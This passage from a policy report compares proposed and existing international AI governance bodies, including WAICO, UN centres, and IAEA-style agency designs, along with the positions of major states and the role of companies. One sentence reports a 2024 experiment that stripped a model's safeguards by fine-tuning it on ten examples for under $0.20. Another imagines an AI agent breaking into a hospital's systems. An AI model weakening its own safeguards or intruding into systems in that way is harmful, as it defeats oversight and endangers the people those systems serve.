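| UN scientific panel | Operating | Criminal misuse, among many subjects | Non-military AI | Nobody's; it assesses evidence |
| WAICO | Signed, still being set up | Neither | Civilian AI | Member states, by cooperation |
| Certifying organisation (Trager and colleagues) | Proposed in 2023 | Safety in general | Civilian AI | States, which regulate companies |
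| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Proposed in 2024 | Safety and security | Frontier AI; military sites unclear | States and companies |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Proposed in 2025 | Safety, with force as a last resort | Large training runs and chip clusters, including military ones | States, armies and companies |

No existing AI body has power over armed forces. The Geneva centre can only advise them, and the weapons talks have not yet produced a rule. An international body could have such power in principle, since the chemical weapons inspectorate supervised the destruction of American and Russian stockpiles.

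Some forces also work on both sides of the division between crime and war. Italy's Carabinieri are a branch of the armed forces that does police work. If they bought face-matching software, the Hague centre's toolkit would suit its use in a search for a suspect in Naples, and the Geneva centre's guidance would suit its use on a mission abroad. Neither centre could stop the Carabinieri from using the software.

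Governments leave armies out of civilian bodies because they face what Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans called a "prisoner's dilemma" in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Each government wants responsible limits but fears that its adversaries will not keep them. A body that exempts armies avoids this problem and can attract members quickly, but each government can then decide for itself which of its projects are military. Of the three agency designs in the table, only the treaty to halt superintelligence clearly covers military data centres, and it is the one that governments are least likely to accept.

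### Who has agreed to what

States consent most explicitly to a treaty body, because each state ratifies the treaty and can usually leave. The two UN centres and the scientific panel are based on resolutions instead. A government that dislikes these bodies cannot easily withdraw from them, but it has little reason to, because they cannot require it to do anything.

Consent is more doubtful where a body puts pressure on countries that never joined. Trager and colleagues would close markets to uncertified countries, Belfield would withhold chips, and Scher and colleagues would allow members to bomb a data centre in a country outside their treaty. A country that adopts rules to keep its supply of chips has arguably consented, but to terms set by others and because it needs the chips.

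WAICO has a firm legal basis but very little to enforce. Anna Sytnik (2026) writes in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that it is a treaty organisation whose members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik sits on an expert council on Russia's role in BRICS, a group of large developing economies.

Each WAICO member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so the 13 or more African signatories could block it by themselves. China has no veto, but the headquarters are in Shanghai, and Sytnik points out that members must consider regional balance when they choose a chair but do not have to rotate the post.

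The IAEA is formally less equal, because 13 of its 35 Board seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would be far less equal, because the United States and China could each veto any decision. MIRI's earlier draft treaty gave other countries more influence. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, appointing or recalling the director would take two-thirds of a 15-member council, so the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

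### Independent findings and the money behind them

An inspectorate is useful only if its staff can report findings that a powerful member dislikes. The IAEA's inspectors can do this, and its Board can act on their findings by simple majority. The UN's scientific panel can publish without any government's approval. WAICO intends to help align AI standards, but it has only a council and a secretariat, with no standing group of independent technical experts. If members disagreed about whether a proposed standard was sound or merely suited Chinese products, WAICO would have no neutral specialists of its own to consult.

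Every method of funding leaves a body dependent on its largest contributors. Assessed dues prevent them from choosing projects, but the United States and China can still pay the IAEA late. Donors to the two UN centres can choose what to support. WAICO would collect annual dues and, with its council's approval, accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik found no cap on a single donor's share, no obligation to publish contributions and no procedure for conflicts of interest, so a Chinese company could become WAICO's main funder without breaking its rules.

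Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the council's members, at first the United States and China, would pay the inspectors. Both would have a strong interest in keeping the inspections going, but other countries would lose one more way to influence the inspections.

### Two classes of state

The NPT lets only five of its parties keep nuclear weapons. All five still have arsenals, despite their promise to negotiate on disarmament. India refused to join and has long called the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its parties. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

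An AI agreement could lock in the lead of the United States and China in a similar way. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A compute threshold would stop a Nigerian company from building its first frontier model while American and Chinese companies kept the ones they had already trained, even though it names no country and so looks fairer than the NPT. The treaty to halt superintelligence would have this effect. A licensing system would be less rigid because a newcomer could qualify if it could buy the chips.

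Countries without a frontier developer may still find such a bargain worthwhile. They would give up little under rules that mainly restrain American and Chinese companies, and they would benefit if the rules prevented an accident. Many governments accepted the NPT for a similar reason, because it also required their neighbours to renounce nuclear weapons.

The charge of discrimination is much stronger when the leading states check themselves, as they would under the 2023 certification plan. The international staff who examined companies for smaller states would gain most of their experience in the countries with the least powerful models. An agency that sent the same inspectors to Texas and Inner Mongolia as to Kenya would treat every state alike, though the United States and China would still be ahead.

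### What developing countries want in return

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from a shortage of computing power. Public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that rent out computing, exist in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries have regions that offer AI chips. The United States and China together have 49 regions with these chips, and all other countries have 52.

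A ministry elsewhere can often either send its data to a foreign provider or run a small open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone may download, on ordinary servers. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would remove the second option and drive users to smuggled chips and unmonitored services. As evidence of smuggling, the paper cites an American case in which a network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

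The United States strengthened this argument in June 2026 when it extended its export controls from chips to online AI services, as Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* explains.

Supporters of an agency reply that access can be part of the bargain, as it was in the NPT. WAICO offers access without inspection. President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. If shared equally among the 134 developing countries that negotiate as a bloc at the UN, that is only seven or eight places per country each year. China will also give 30 countries its MAZU weather-warning system. The training pledge has little competition, though. A June 2026 study cited in aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* compared 15 AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work.

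AI is harder to share safely than nuclear technology. The IAEA can help a hospital treat cancer without bringing the country closer to a bomb, but the same AI model may be both useful and dangerous. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method also worked on a closed model that customers could retrain through its developer's service, so banning open weights would not have prevented it. An agency could more safely offer rented computing time or finished applications, but recipients would then depend on whoever ran the computers, which many developing countries want to avoid.

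Gomes would instead build safeguards into chips and have regional bodies check them, under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Brazil and Argentina set a precedent in 1991, when they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material alongside the IAEA. Countries might accept regional inspectors more readily than officials from Washington or Beijing. The chip safeguards would take much longer to put in place than the regional bodies, because chips with the necessary security features would take years to replace those already in use.

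### The American position

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in February 2026. President Donald Trump also rejected it at the General Assembly on 22 September, calling international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump said the United States would encourage AI rather than "rein it in", but would watch the technology closely.

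The United States is willing to organise other countries when it leads the group. Its Pax Silica initiative coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among partners that include India and the European Union. By August, American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kazakhstan has already joined both, which breaks no rule because the letter was only a draft. Washington's response to Kazakhstan will show how serious the warning is.

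### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The list on the Russian site 360.ru (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Serbia and ten African countries. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China now counts 38 founding members.

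No G7 or EU country has joined Waico, and neither have four of the 11 BRICS members, including India. The Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az (2026) reported in October that China had invited the European Commission. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

China was the first member to ratify. On 9 November its foreign ministry told reporters that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, and referred to the organisation as still to be brought into operation (Xinhua). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru (2026), but that does not mean WAICO has begun work.

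WAICO has little to do with security. Its agreement covers only civilian AI, and the main functions listed by the Russian news agency Interfax (2026) are aligning technical standards, making systems work together and encouraging open-source development. The Russian descriptions also mention *bezopasnost*, a word that can mean either safety or security, but none describes inspections. WAICO will probably resemble the UN's training centres more than the IAEA.

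China's wider policy gives some indication of how it might respond to an inspectorate. In July it submitted a paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity arguing that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in technology. A government could cite that principle to keep inspectors out of its data centres. But China accepts nuclear and chemical inspectors, so the principle need not rule out a treaty it helped to write.

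Some WAICO members also support stronger oversight. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa endorsed the September call to explore an institution that could "enable verification", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. They seem to want both Chinese technology and an international check on frontier models.

### Russian doubts

Russia helped found WAICO, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said he expected membership to help sell Russian technology abroad. In November, Russia also won a vote on its AI resolution in a General Assembly committee. Western countries opposed the resolution, partly because of its principles on the open exchange of technology, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

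On 5 October, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. Responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, he said that verifying one would be practically impossible because advanced projects are secret, the technology has huge numbers of users, and developers can build it into many kinds of system. Lenta.ru probably raised the question because of a Washington Post report, which it covered the same day, that Russia and the United States had in effect blocked a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

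Kozyulin was not speaking for the Russian government. The argument is convincing for small drones, whose software an army can change in minutes. It is weaker for limits on the largest training runs, which need large data centres. It also does not show whether Russia would accept an inspection system that worked.

Hickok and colleagues note that Guterres is stepping down after a decade as Secretary-General. Supporters of an agency will soon lose their most prominent ally at the UN, and his successor may be less willing to argue with all three governments.

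### Companies at the table

Companies own most of the systems that an AI agency would inspect, and they employ many of the people who understand those systems. Microsoft also helps fund the UN's disarmament institute in Geneva, and a few members of the UN's scientific panel work at large technology firms.

Companies have a more prominent role in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched in July 2026. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker, it has no members from civil society, universities, or the American or Chinese governments.

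Critics told the head of the ITU in an open letter that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety researcher who signed the letter, argues that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people. The campaign group Access Now planned a rival meeting called "Not AI for Good".

Including industry has practical advantages. A chip register would need information from Nvidia and TSMC, and engineers can tell officials when a proposed rule is impossible to follow. Gomes thinks that persuading chipmakers to install monitoring features would be harder than designing the features. These are reasons to consult companies and require them to provide data, but neither step requires giving them seats where civil society has none. In the chemical weapons inspectorate, governments represent their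 industries, and companies still have to admit inspectors.

The commission cannot make rules, so Livingstone and the other critics may have lost less than they fear by being left off it. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it. The ITU modelled it on a commission set up in 2010 to promote broadband. After 15 years of that commission's work, a quarter of the world's people were still offline.

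Technical standards may matter more. At the same summit, the ITU started a working group on verifying the identity of AI agents, backed by Huawei, China Mobile, the French arms and electronics company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, such a standard could determine whether investigators can trace it to an owner. Civil society groups can sometimes shape such designs early. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Hickok and colleagues work, says its proposal for an international panel on AI informed the UN advisers' recommendations. But a rights group would have to send a specialist to months of technical meetings to influence the standard on agents, and Huawei can afford that far more easily.
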